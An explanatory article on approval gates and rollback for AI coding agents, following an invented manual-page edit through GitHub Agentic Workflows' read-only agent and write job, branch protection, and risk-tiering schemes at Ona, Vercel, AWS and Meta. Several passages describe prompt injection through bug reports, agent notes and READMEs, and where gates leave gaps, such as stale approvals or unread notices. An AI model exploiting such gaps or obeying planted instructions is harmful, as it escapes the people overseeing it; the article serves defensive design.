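# Approval gates and rollback for low-risk AI agent tasks

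## What are an approval gate and a rollback?

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent's proposed action, or its finished work, waits until a person or a program accepts it. Rollback means returning a system to its state before the agent's change, or cancelling the change's effects as far as possible. Organisations combine the two when they hand small jobs to agents, such as updating documentation, writing tests or preparing drafts. GitHub, which hosts software projects, lists the first two among the uses of Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents on a schedule or in response to events. Organisations hope that the gate stops most bad changes and that someone can undo the few that get through.

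An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool call is a short structured request that the model writes, such as to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software outside the model executes the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes coding agents as systems that break a goal into steps, run tools and code, and refine their own output with little human oversight.

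### One edit to a manual page

Most of the evidence on gates and rollback comes from software projects, so this section follows one small change through such a project. The example is invented but ordinary.

A backup program has an option, `--keep`, that sets how many old backups it stores. The developers rename the option `--retention` and leave the old name working for existing users. The program's manual page, which explains each option, still lists only `--keep`. An agent that runs every night compares recent code changes with the documentation and finds the mismatch.

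The program's files are in a repository, which also stores the history of changes to them. Each recorded change is a commit. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of commits that leaves the shared version alone. Before the agent edits anything, the software that runs it saves a checkpoint, a state to which the agent's session or files can return. On its first attempt, the agent replaces `--keep` in every text file, including old release notes where the old name was correct. It goes back to the checkpoint and edits only the manual page, but it writes `--retain`, which the program does not accept. The agent found that name in a developer's early message about the change.

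The agent then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Merging means accepting the changes into the shared version. A reviewer can see the discussion, the commits, the results of automatic checks and the exact lines that changed. To show unfinished work, the agent could instead open a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it ready.

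Automatic checks are programs that run on each proposed change. In this project, one check builds the manual page and another looks for broken links. Both pass because neither runs the real program with the option.

Projects can require such checks, and a person's review, before a change can be merged. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists an approving review from another collaborator and a pass on every required check as common requirements. The merge button stays disabled until both are met. Here a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, sees a tidy one-line edit with green marks beside it and approves. The wrong name has now passed two gates, the automated checks and the maintainer's review. The maintainer merges the change, and the new page appears on the project's website a few minutes later.

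Four days later, a user complains that a command copied from the manual fails, and a maintainer presses the Revert button. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, the button creates a new pull request that reverses the original merge, and someone must then merge it. Recovery on GitHub therefore goes through its own gate and needs a person with write permission. If the revert runs into conflicts, the maintainer may have to revert individual commits instead. Git, the underlying version-control program, works the same way. Arch Linux's *git-revert* manual page describes a revert as new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, so the mistake and its reversal both stay in the history.

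The manual page now lists `--keep` again, which still works but is not the option's current name. A revert restores an earlier state whether or not that state was right, so someone still has to change the page to `--retention`.

### Approving an action, a plan or a result

In the example, the maintainer approved a finished result. An organisation could have put the gate at a different point in the task, and where the gate sits determines what the approver can see.

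One option is to approve each action separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, does this in its standard setting, asking for approval before every file write and shell command. The advantage is that a person can stop the agent before it deletes a folder or sends a message. But the approver has to stay at the keyboard and sees the work only in fragments. Someone who approves "edit this file" and then "run this build" may never look at the resulting page as a reader would. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes settings that let users decide whether the agent asks before an action, and rules that approve particular tools in advance or block them.

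A person can instead approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to the training page *3.3 Code modes and extras*, the agent reads files and explores, then proposes a plan without editing the code. For the manual page, the plan might be to replace `--keep` with `--retain`. A developer who remembered the option's real name would catch the error before the agent edited the page, but couldn't catch it if the plan only said to update the page to match the recent renaming. The agent may also carry out an approved plan badly.

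Some people would put the gate even earlier, at the instructions a person gives the agent. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examines documents about how software projects should cope with agents. Six of them propose reviewing the agent's instructions, four instead of reviewing the generated code and two before reviewing it. The manual page shows the problem with reviewing the instructions instead of the output. The instruction to keep the documentation in step with the code was sound, and a reviewer could have approved it every night without catching the error, which came in afterwards.

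Approving the result means reviewing the complete change, usually as a pull request. One decision covers the whole job, and the agent can work unsupervised for an hour. The edit does no harm while it waits on its branch. But the gate covers only what is in the pull request. If the agent had emailed all the program's users while working, refusing to merge would not recall the emails. Approving results therefore works best when the agent can affect little else. For that reason, GitHub gives agents in its Agentic Workflows read-only access by default, and a separate job applies the changes they propose.

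Approval of the result is still the usual arrangement in software, though people disagree about its future. Of the 44 documents in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that take a position on pull requests, 18 propose keeping them and adding tools or extending them, 12 propose restricting who may submit them, and 11 propose replacing them with another unit of work. Only one proposes abolishing both pull requests and human review. These are published opinions and do not measure what projects do.

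### Preventing a mistake and recovering from one

An approval gate acts before a change takes effect, and rollback acts after. A simple calculation explains why an organisation may ask for less approval when a change is easy to undo.

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits like the one above, and two of them contain an error. A reviewer spends five minutes on each edit and catches one of the two errors, so it takes 500 minutes of a person's time to keep one error from publication. In general, if a review takes time *c*, a share *p* of changes is faulty, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the faulty ones, the review time per error caught is *c*/(*pd*), which here is 5/(0.02 × 0.5) = 500 minutes. Review is worthwhile only if the harm a published error does before anyone notices, plus the work of undoing it, outweighs that time.

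Rollback reduces the harm from a published error. With a working Revert button, one wrong option name in a manual probably won't waste eight hours of anybody's time. A wrong command that deletes a customer's records may do far more harm, which makes five minutes of review worthwhile. Many organisations use this reasoning to sort changes into risk tiers, and they give every change in a tier the same level of checking. Automated checks are worth improving as well as review. Running every command in the manual against the real program would take almost no time or effort per edit, and it would have caught `--retain`.

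However, a change that is easy to reverse can still be hard to notice. The revert in the example took a minute, but for four days nobody knew it was needed, and on a page with fewer readers the error might have stayed for a year. A gate applies to every change that reaches it, while rollback only helps after a person or a tool detects the fault. An organisation that relaxes its gates because it can roll changes back is therefore also relying on its readers, tests or monitoring to catch errors.

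Recovery also takes preparation. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, part of a guide to working with coding agents, describes an agent that renames a function, updates the twelve places that call it, adjusts the tests and edits the documentation. These edits depend on one another, so if a bug then appears and the team goes back to just after the renaming, the twelve callers still use the old name and the code does not work. SE-ML recommends starting from a state in which all tests pass, saving a checkpoint after each piece of verified work, and then choosing the smallest rollback that leaves everything consistent. Without these checkpoints, the team may have to discard the whole session to undo one bad step.

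### AIDev, a record of agents' pull requests

Many studies of how agents' changes fare in practice use AIDev, a collection of pull requests from public GitHub projects. Li and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada, assembled it. It covers OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They found the pull requests by searching for traces that the agents leave, such as a branch name that begins with `codex/`, Devin's own account name, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. The collection therefore omits pull requests in which an agent left no such trace.

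AIDev has grown since its first release, so two papers that use it may draw on quite different data. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe a release twice the size of the original and a curated subset from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Researchers mostly use this subset because it includes reviews, comments and the changed lines. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, gives the pull requests' dates as 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, use a later snapshot that adds a sixth agent, Google Jules.

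| Version of AIDev | Pull requests | Repositories | Period covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 456,535 | 61,453 | December 2024 to 22 June 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Popular projects in the first release (500 stars or more) | 7,122 | 856 | same | Li and colleagues |
| Larger release | 932,791 | 116,211 | up to 1 August 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Curated subset (more than 100 stars) | 33,596 | 2,807 | 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025 | Li and colleagues, dates from Russo |
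| Later snapshot, six agents | 71,677 | 6,673 | December 2024 to October 2025 | Yu and colleagues |

The counts and dates vary slightly between papers. For example, *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gives 4 August 2025 as the end of the collection. The label "AIDev-pop" first meant the 7,122 pull requests but now usually means the 33,596. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) classifies 3,887 of the 33,596, about 12%, as documentation changes.

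The curated subset contains 21,799 pull requests from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so an average over the whole subset largely reflects Codex. Yu and colleagues show that this imbalance can reverse a comparison. In their snapshot, maintainers merged 55.6% of the pull requests with a co-author line and 77.5% of those without one. But Codex rarely adds the line, and projects merge 82.9% of its pull requests. When Codex is excluded, pull requests with the line have a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than those without it.

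The dominance of Codex also doesn't mean that developers everywhere preferred it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which counts commits instead of pull requests, attributes 850,157 to Claude Code and 843 to Codex in data up to autumn 2025. The two counts probably differ so much because the methods detect different traces.

A merge in AIDev is also weaker evidence of approval than it seems. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, and the same developer may then merge them. Russo found that only 24.2% of the pull requests in the curated subset received a formal review, and that 57.7% of the merged ones were merged within six minutes of opening. The records often do not show whether a person or a bot merged a pull request. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in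 which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

Comparisons with human work also need care. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to match 3,760 agent pull requests with human ones of similar date and size from the same projects. They found no candidate for 2,194 of the agent pull requests.

Finally, even AIDev's latest snapshot ends in October 2025, five months before Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions that a user would otherwise make. Newer samples have their own biases. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 18,375 agent-supported pull requests, split fairly evenly among Codex, Copilot and Claude Code, but they all come from Java projects, and the median project has three stars. AIDev's merge rates show how GitHub projects received the agents of 2025, so they are a starting guess for a team deciding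 how closely to check a newer agent.

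## How is an approval gate built?

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the read-only agent records each proposed change as a structured request, which GitHub calls a "safe output". A separate write job checks each request before applying the change. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the write job may publish a comment, change a label or even merge a pull request automatically, so a person takes part only if the project's settings require it.

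### What the agent can read

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires that the agent hold only a read token. The write credentials stay in the write job. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore gains read access and can file requests, but would also have to break into the write job to change anything directly.

GitHub also keeps other secrets, such as the keys for outside services, away from the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the workflows run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, where such keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. An agent that reads bug reports and web pages may come across instructions that an attacker planted there, an attack called prompt injection. Without access to the keys, the agent can't reveal them even if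 it follows those instructions.

Reading can still do harm if the agent repeats what it read. An agent working on a private repository could paste a customer's name into a public comment. By default, GitHub restricts what workflows on private repositories can send to public places, but a workflow's author can turn this off.

An agent's notes from earlier runs need similar care. If a run that answers a stranger's bug report can write to the same notes that a later run for the maintainers reads, the stranger can plant false information for the later run to act on. The specification sorts runs into four levels of trust and keeps each level's notes on a separate branch. A run can read notes from more trusted runs, but not from less trusted ones.

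### How the agent asks for a change

The agent makes a request with a tool call, just as it does to open a file. For example, to report a problem, it calls `create_issue` with a title and a description to request a new GitHub issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. A small server next to the agent checks the request's format and adds it to a file. The agent gets a receipt that confirms only that the server recorded the request, since nothing has happened on GitHub yet.

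To change files, the agent edits its own copy of the repository and commits the result. The software exports the commits as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the write job then fetches the latest version of the target branch, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request.

The specification sets the order in which the write job handles requests:

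1. It checks that each request has the right fields.
2. It counts the requests of each type against the configured maximum.
3. It cleans the text, for example by removing invisible characters and disabling commands that might set off other automated tools.
4. If the project has a list of permitted websites, it removes links to any others.
5. It compares the target repository with the list of permitted ones.
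6. It fills in references, such as the number of an issue that the agent asked for earlier in the same run.

The write job makes changes on GitHub only after these steps. It ignores any field the format does not define, so the agent can't add its own instructions to the request.

The same design works for other products. In Jira, which many companies use to track tasks, an agent can ask the write job to create a ticket, edit its title or description, comment on it or add a label. The agent cannot ask to change a ticket's status. Teams often record an approval by changing the status, so this restriction keeps the agent from approving its own work in Jira.

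### Setting the limits

The project with the backup manual might use these settings for its nightly agent:

```yaml
on:
  schedule: daily
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    base-branch: main
    max: 1
    draft: true
    expires: 14
    reviewers: [manual-maintainer]
    excluded-files: ["site/build/**"]
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
    fallback-as-issue: true
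```

No other repository appears in the settings, so the agent can propose changes only to its own. An author who wants it to work elsewhere has to list the other repositories. GitHub's documents are inconsistent about what the list can contain. Under the specification, names must be exact and wildcards are not allowed, but the user documentation says that patterns such as `org/*` are allowed, as is a lone `*`, which lets the agent pick any repository while it runs. A team should therefore check what its own list permits rather than rely on the stricter document.

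The `base-branch` line sets the pull request's target branch. The agent can choose another only if the author has listed it under `allowed-base-branches`. The write job also adds a random suffix to the name of the agent's new branch to avoid clashing with an existing one.

With `max: 1`, an agent that asks for two pull requests gets neither. When requests of one type exceed their limit, the specification rejects all of them, because carrying out only some could leave the project in an inconsistent state. The write job counts each type separately, so if the settings also allowed five comments, the agent could post all five in addition to its one pull request.

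The `draft: true` line makes every pull request a draft, and the agent can't override it. The `expires` line closes the pull request after 14 days. The write job leaves the website's generated pages out of the patch because they match `excluded-files`. If the organisation's settings forbid automated jobs from opening pull requests, `fallback-as-issue` makes the write job open an issue with a link to the branch instead.

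According to GitHub, pull requests that come from these workflows do not start the project's automatic checks unless the author configures a way to trigger them. A maintainer who is used to seeing failed checks in red could see no red and assume that the checks had passed, when they had never run.

### When the agent also edits a dependency file

Suppose the agent corrects the manual page and then notices that the website's build tool is out of date. It raises the tool's version number in `package.json`, the file that lists the outside packages a JavaScript project installs. This changes one line, like the edit to the manual, but the next installation may download and run new third-party code.

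GitHub protects `package.json` and other dependency lists, the `.github/` folder that holds the project's automated jobs, and files of instructions for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. It also protects `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md` and `CHANGELOG.md`, because agents often read these files as background, and a sentence planted in a README could steer later agents. A team that wants an agent to maintain its README therefore has to lift the protection for that file.

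Under the settings above, the write job finds `package.json` in the patch and files an issue instead of opening a pull request. The issue warns about the protected file and contains a link for creating the pull request by hand. The correction to the manual also has to wait because it is in the same patch. A maintainer can read the patch and create the pull request, or reject the patch and run the agent again.

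Other settings would have led to different results:

| Setting | The edit to `package.json` | The edit to the manual |
|---|---|---|
| `protected-files: blocked` | The write job rejects it with an error | Rejected with it |
| `protected-files: fallback-to-issue` | Waits in an issue for a person | Waits with it |
| `protected-files: allowed` | Goes into the pull request | Goes into the pull request |
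| `package.json` under `excluded-files` | The write job drops it from the patch | Goes into the pull request alone |
| `allowed-files: docs/**` | The write job rejects it as outside the list | Rejected with it |

GitHub's newer documentation also mentions a `request-review` setting, which holds back automatic merging and requires an independent review.

The names `excluded-files` and `exclude` are easy to confuse. Listing a file under `excluded-files` removes the agent's edits to it, while listing it under `exclude` inside `protected-files` removes the file's protection and lets the edits through.

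For a documentation agent, `allowed-files` is probably the best of these limits. The write job rejects any patch that touches a file outside `docs/`, so nobody has to foresee every dangerous file. Using `excluded-files` to drop a file from the patch is more convenient, but the rest of the patch may depend on that file.

### Who has to approve

The `reviewers` line in the settings requests a review from `manual-maintainer`, but it doesn't block merging until the review is done. GitHub warns that a successful review request does not prove that the repository enforces human approval. Branch protection, GitHub's rules for a branch such as `main`, can enforce it by requiring reviews and checks before merging. Without those requirements, anyone with write access can merge the agent's work before anyone has read it.

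A project can also choose reviewers by file path. It does this in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

```text
/docs/          @backup-project/manual-team
/package.json   @backup-project/build-team
```

If branch protection requires approval from code owners, someone from the manual team must approve a change to the manual, and someone from the build team must approve a new package version. `CODEOWNERS` is itself a protected file, because an agent that could rewrite it might remove a reviewer from its later changes.

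File paths are only a rough guide to who knows whether a change is correct. The wrong option name `--retain` was in the `docs/` folder, so these rules would send it to the manual team. The developer who renamed the option was more likely to spot the mistake. A project could list developers as joint owners of the pages that describe their code, but by default GitHub requires approval from only one owner, who might still be the wrong person.

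Comments and new issues have no pull request to review, so a project can require approval for the whole write job instead. On GitHub Actions, an environment is a named set of credentials with rules about when a job may use them. One possible rule lists people, one of whom must approve before the write job can start. This is the strongest gate in the design because it comes before anything appears on GitHub. It is also the most tiresome, since a person has to respond to every run that reaches it. The specification describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation, and it relies mainly on the limits instead.

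If an author's settings let an agent submit reviews without restricting their type, the agent may submit an approval. GitHub recommends allowing the agent only to comment.

### Approving one exact version

If an approval still counts after the agent pushes new commits, the project can merge text that no reviewer has seen. For example, the maintainer might approve the edit to the manual, and five minutes later a developer might ask the agent to shorten an example on the same page. The agent then pushes another commit to the same pull request. Agents make this more likely because they can produce new commits within minutes of a comment. Agentic Workflows has a request type for such follow-up commits, `push-to-pull-request-branch`.

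Tying the approval to the content fixes this. Git gives every commit a hash, a string computed from the commit's files and history, so any change to the files produces a different hash. The gate stores the hash of the version the reviewer saw with the approval, and lets a change take effect only if its hash matches. In the example, the new commit changes the hash, so the approval lapses and the maintainer has to look again.

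GitHub offers a form of this as an optional branch protection rule that dismisses earlier approvals when someone pushes new changes to the pull request. Another optional rule requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push. That rule matters for coding agents that work through a developer's account, because it stops the developer from being the only approver of commits the agent pushed in their name.

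The same problem arises when the reviewer is an agent. The agent may spend ten minutes on one version while a developer uploads the next. GitHub attaches the review to the commit that was current when the agent's run began, so the review does not appear to cover the newer version.

Requests that never become commits must also stay unchanged after they are checked. For example, an agent can attach a text file to an issue by giving the file's path. If the request contained only the path, the file could change between the checks and publication. The server therefore copies the file's contents into the request, and the write job never opens the path.

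In GitHub's staged mode, the write job shows the comments and pull requests it would have created, without creating them. When the author turns staged mode off and runs the workflow for real, the agent starts afresh and may write something different. Staged mode is good for testing a new workflow, but a team shouldn't treat approval of a preview as approval of the later output.

Even an unchanged edit can become wrong while it waits. If the developers rename `--retention` again after the maintainer has approved the manual page, the hash still matches but the page is out of date. Git won't report a conflict, because one change is in the program and the other is in the manual, and Git reports conflicts only when two changes touch the same or neighbouring lines. A project can require its checks to run again on the latest code before a merge, but this helps only if a check compares the manual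 with the program.

### Refusal and silence

When the write job rejects a patch because of a blocked file, GitHub creates a failure report that names the file and shows which setting would send such changes to a person. The write job also cancels the run's non-code requests, because the agent might otherwise post a comment saying the manual is fixed when no pull request exists.

An author can let an agent make one request depend on another, so that a comment, for example, waits for a ticket update to succeed. If the comment then fails, the ticket keeps its update. GitHub states that these dependencies do not roll back operations that have already succeeded.

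A refusal isn't always final, because the write job's input stays in storage and an administrator or maintainer can replay it later without rerunning the agent. This is useful after a network fault. It also lets them overrule GitHub's threat detection, an automated scan of the agent's output, when it has blocked the requests.

A person refuses a pull request by closing it, which leaves the shared version unchanged. If nobody responds, the result depends on the settings. With `expires: 14`, GitHub closes the pull request after two weeks without applying the change. An environment can instead have a wait timer, which holds the write job for a fixed period and then releases it. If the timer is the only rule, the change goes through unless someone objects in time, even when everyone who might object is on holiday. For a change that is hard to undo, a team should require an approval, not only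 a delay.

A stalled agent can also go unnoticed. GitHub's failure reports leave out runs in which no job started, because those runs may just be waiting for someone's permission. If a nightly documentation agent stalled this way, the only sign would be that no pull requests arrived.

By default, GitHub treats a run as a failure if the agent neither files a request nor calls a tool named `noop`, for "no operation". The agent's instructions should tell it to call `noop` when nothing needs to change and to explain why. The call records only the agent's own account, so it doesn't prove that the manual was up to date.

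### What the gate leaves unchecked

These limits apply only to changes made through the write job. GitHub recommends that route for code and documentation but still lets a workflow author give the workflow direct write permission. An agent with that permission can bypass the limits on allowed files and maximum count. A team auditing its gates has to check the workflow's permissions as well as the safe-output settings.

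More importantly, the design controls where an agent can write but does not check whether what it writes is true. The edit with `--retain` would pass every test in this chain because it has the right format, is the only pull request of the night, targets `main`, changes one unprotected page, and contains no suspicious link. The write job cannot detect that the backup program rejects the option.

The specification's discussion of prompt injection lists plausible but inappropriate content within the configured limits as a remaining risk, and suggests monitoring and periodic review. An accidental mistake gets through in the same way as a planted one. A check that runs the manual's commands would stop `--retain` at the gate only if the agent's pull requests trigger the check and branch protection requires it to pass.

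## How do organisations decide which changes are trivial?

Suppose the backup project adds a check that runs every command in its manual. The maintainers then have to decide whether to keep reading the nightly agent's edits or accept any edit that passes the check. Companies that run many agents face this choice for thousands of changes a week, so they write rules that mark some changes as low-risk and let those skip human review.

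### What makes a change low-risk

Most rules for deciding which changes are trivial use the same few properties. One is how easily a change can be reversed, and some designs define formal classes for this. A maintainer can undo an edit to a manual page by clicking a button, but if an agent deletes a column from a customer database, reverting the code does not restore the data.

A change's blast radius depends on what it can reach, not on its length, as the one-line edit to `package.json` showed. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* similarly contrasts a documentation fix with a change to authentication, the code that checks who a user is.

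Organisations also ask whether a program can check the result. A compiler and a good set of tests can check a renamed function fairly well, but no program can confirm that a paragraph explains the function clearly. How soon someone would notice an error also matters. Users complain about a broken sign-up page within minutes, but the wrong option name stayed in the backup manual for four days.

An agent's track record describes the source of a change rather than the change itself. If the agent's last 500 edits caused no trouble, the next one is probably safe too, as long as the model, the instructions and the kind of code stay the same.

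A change can look trivial by one of these standards but not by another. The manual edit was easy to undo but hard to notice, so a rule based only on reversibility would let it through.

### From file names to risk scores

The simplest rules depend on the kind of task. Greptile and cubic both sell AI reviewers that can approve pull requests without a person. Greptile lets a project set the highest risk level its reviewer may approve, and recommends the "Low" setting for documentation, tests, styling and small code changes. cubic's *Auto-approval* names documentation updates, test-only changes and small configuration edits as candidates, if cubic's own review finds no problems. A project can enforce part of such a rule with a file-path limit such as `allowed-files`.

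A longer checklist can cover changes of any kind. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes the one at Ona, a company that sells tools for running coding agents. For two weeks the team recorded the pull requests to which a human reviewer had added nothing except approval. It then wrote six conditions, all of which a low-risk change must meet:

1. It adds and deletes fewer than 1,000 lines in total.
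2. It does not change protobuf files, which define how programs exchange data.
3. It does not change the structure of a database.
4. It does not change infrastructure or the configuration of automatic checks.
5. It does not change how users log in or what they may do.
6. It does not change audit logs or monitoring.

Ona's agent applies the conditions. Engineers may not classify their own changes, because they would be tempted to call them low-risk. A person still has to press the merge button for any change the agent approves. The last of the conditions probably reflects how soon people notice errors, since a fault in the monitoring can hide later faults elsewhere.

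Ona's method for arriving at its list has a weakness, because a reviewer who adds nothing may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked closely. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so the results don't show whether changes that meet the six conditions are safe.

Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to label each pull request in one of its largest repositories HIGH or LOW, based on the title, description and changed lines. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers visual changes, tests, documentation, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the change as evidence before it gives the label, which makes it less likely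 to rely on the title alone. Whatever the label, a person must review any pull request that changes 100 or more files or touches a path protected by `CODEOWNERS`.

According to Vercel, the model labels 92% of security changes HIGH, compared with 0.4% of documentation changes. About one security change in twelve therefore gets the LOW label, although some may be harmless and the fixed rules may catch others.

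Vercel first recorded the labels without acting on them, then showed them to engineers, who could mark a label as incorrect. It then let changes labelled LOW merge without human review. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 that someone chose to review anyway. These figures include changes that people wrote. If the unreviewed changes had the same true revert rate as the reviewed ones, 0.39%, there would be about a 7% chance of no reverts among 671. The result fits Vercel's conclusion that skipping review did no harm, but there were only two reverts in total, and engineers may have chosen to review the more doubtful changes.

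Other designs calculate a score. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* proposes that an agent on its code-hosting service calculate a weighted score, hidden from users, and convert it into a risk level of Low, Medium, High or Critical. The agent would assess each merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) once, when it opens or becomes ready for review, and would not reassess it when someone asks for another review. If the coding agent then pushed more commits, the merge request could become riskier and keep its old label. Tying the label to one commit would solve this problem, as it does for outdated approvals.

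### AWS's tiers and the standard change

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes advice for customers who build agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility:

| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent acts alone |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent acts, and the operators know about it |
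| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person's approval |

In the backup project, the agent could edit a branch on its own and publish the corrected page with a notice to the maintainers, but it would need approval to email every user about the new option. AWS recommends having a gateway enforce these tiers before the agent's tool call goes through, rather than only stating them in a policy document.

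The middle tier depends on somebody reading the notifications. If an agent sends forty a day, the maintainers may stop opening them, and the agent will then be doing medium-risk work without oversight.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* describes a similar scheme for changes to the agents themselves. Minor rewording of an agent's prompt needs only automated checks. Connecting the agent to a new tool also requires a colleague's review, and giving it more autonomy requires approval from the technical lead and the business owner. The lowest tier is for edits that cannot materially alter the agent's behaviour. However, changing a few words in a prompt can affect that behaviour a great deal, so someone has to judge which rewordings are minor.

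These lowest tiers resemble an older category, the "standard change" in ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for managing IT services. A standard change is low-risk, well understood and authorised in advance. For example, a technician who replaces a worn-out laptop follows a written procedure that the organisation has already approved, and does not ask for permission each time.

Advance approval makes sense for changes that always follow the same steps, but an AI agent may make a different edit each time it receives the same instruction.

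### How RADAR sorts changes at Meta

Meta separates fixed procedures from AI-generated edits when it decides which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), where a "diff" is a proposed change. RADAR can approve and merge some changes without human involvement, and it sends the rest to human reviewers.

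Meta built the system because its engineers were producing more code than their colleagues could review. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR first identifies where a change came from. Some changes come from deterministic codemods, programs that make one fixed edit throughout the code, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its successor. Because the program fully determines each edit, Meta's engineers review the codemod once and then accept everything it produces, which in effect makes its edits standard changes. RADAR does not run an AI review or a risk score on them individually.

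In other codemods, a language model writes each edit, and the result varies with the surrounding code. Such a codemod might edit the first 200 files correctly and the next one incorrectly. RADAR therefore gives every such change a risk score and an AI review.

A third source is RACER, Meta's coding agent, which lands about 3,000 changes a week. RACER works from prewritten runbooks, each with instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each runbook must qualify for RADAR separately. Changes by human engineers can also qualify, under rules about the author's role and experience.

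| Source | AI review of each change | Risk score needed by default | 60-day record | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No | None | No | No |
| AI codemod | Yes | Among the safest 20% | No | No |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Among the safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes | Yes |
| Human engineer | Yes | Among the safest 5% | No | No |

To meet the 60-day record requirement, a runbook must have landed a minimum number of changes and caused no production incidents in that time. Engineers must also have rejected few of its changes and reverted few. Adams and colleagues do not give the cut-offs. Two runbooks that make identical edits can be treated differently if engineers have often reverted one runbook's changes.

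The minimum number matters because a short clean record is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. If a runbook has made *n* changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 1% after 300 changes and 0.1% after 3,000. Reverts and rejections are likely to be more common than incidents, so they can show sooner that a runbook is going wrong.

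Meta's risk score, the Diff Risk Score, comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses the thresholds as percentiles. P20, the default for runbooks, admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk. P50 admits the half with the lowest predicted risk, and Meta reserves it for a list of runbooks with strong safety records. The default for human engineers is P5, which is stricter than both runbook thresholds. Departments can set their own thresholds, and one in effect skips the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

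A percentile only ranks changes against each other. If all the changes at a company became riskier, the safest half would still pass a P50 threshold. Meta therefore also needs to watch how many incidents occur, and it can pause automation for a source that causes an incident.

The AI reviewer reads the changed code and sorts each part into safe and risky kinds. The safe kinds include documentation and comment updates, added tests, formatting and the removal of unused code. The reviewer can accept a change automatically only if it finds only safe kinds and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. An approved automated change is then merged after a set period unless a person rejects it first.

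RADAR also keeps a list of runbooks that may never land changes without human oversight, for example because they have caused incidents. It excludes any runbook whose name contains certain words, including "test", because Meta does not want automation to change its test infrastructure unsupervised. Faulty tests can hide product faults that working tests might catch.

The exclusion is crude because it goes by the runbook's name. A runbook called `generate-tests` would need human review, while a test added by a runbook for removing unused code might land without it. If the filter matches "test" anywhere in a name, it would also exclude a runbook called `use-latest-api`, because "latest" ends in "test". Such a mistake only adds an unnecessary review, so a crude filter is easier to defend here than in a rule that let changes through.

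### Meta's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, and it has reached 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that the median time spent waiting for and under review was 35% shorter for changes RADAR reviewed than for changes people reviewed. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. A duration cannot fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

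RADAR's changes were reverted a third as often as other changes at Meta and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues give only these ratios, so a reader cannot tell whether RADAR causes one incident in ten thousand changes or one in a million.

The ratios also compare different kinds of change. RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause incidents, so their incident rate would be lower even if its AI reviewer caught nothing. This effect can be large. In the paper's illustration of the risk score, the score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at 0.6/0.1 = 6 times the average rate, and the others at 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times the average. Sorting alone would therefore make the flagged group's rate more than 13 times the other group's.

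The figures therefore support Meta's way of selecting changes more than they support its automated review. To compare RADAR's review with a person's, Meta would have to assign eligible changes to one or the other at random. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, but the footnote reporting this is ambiguous.

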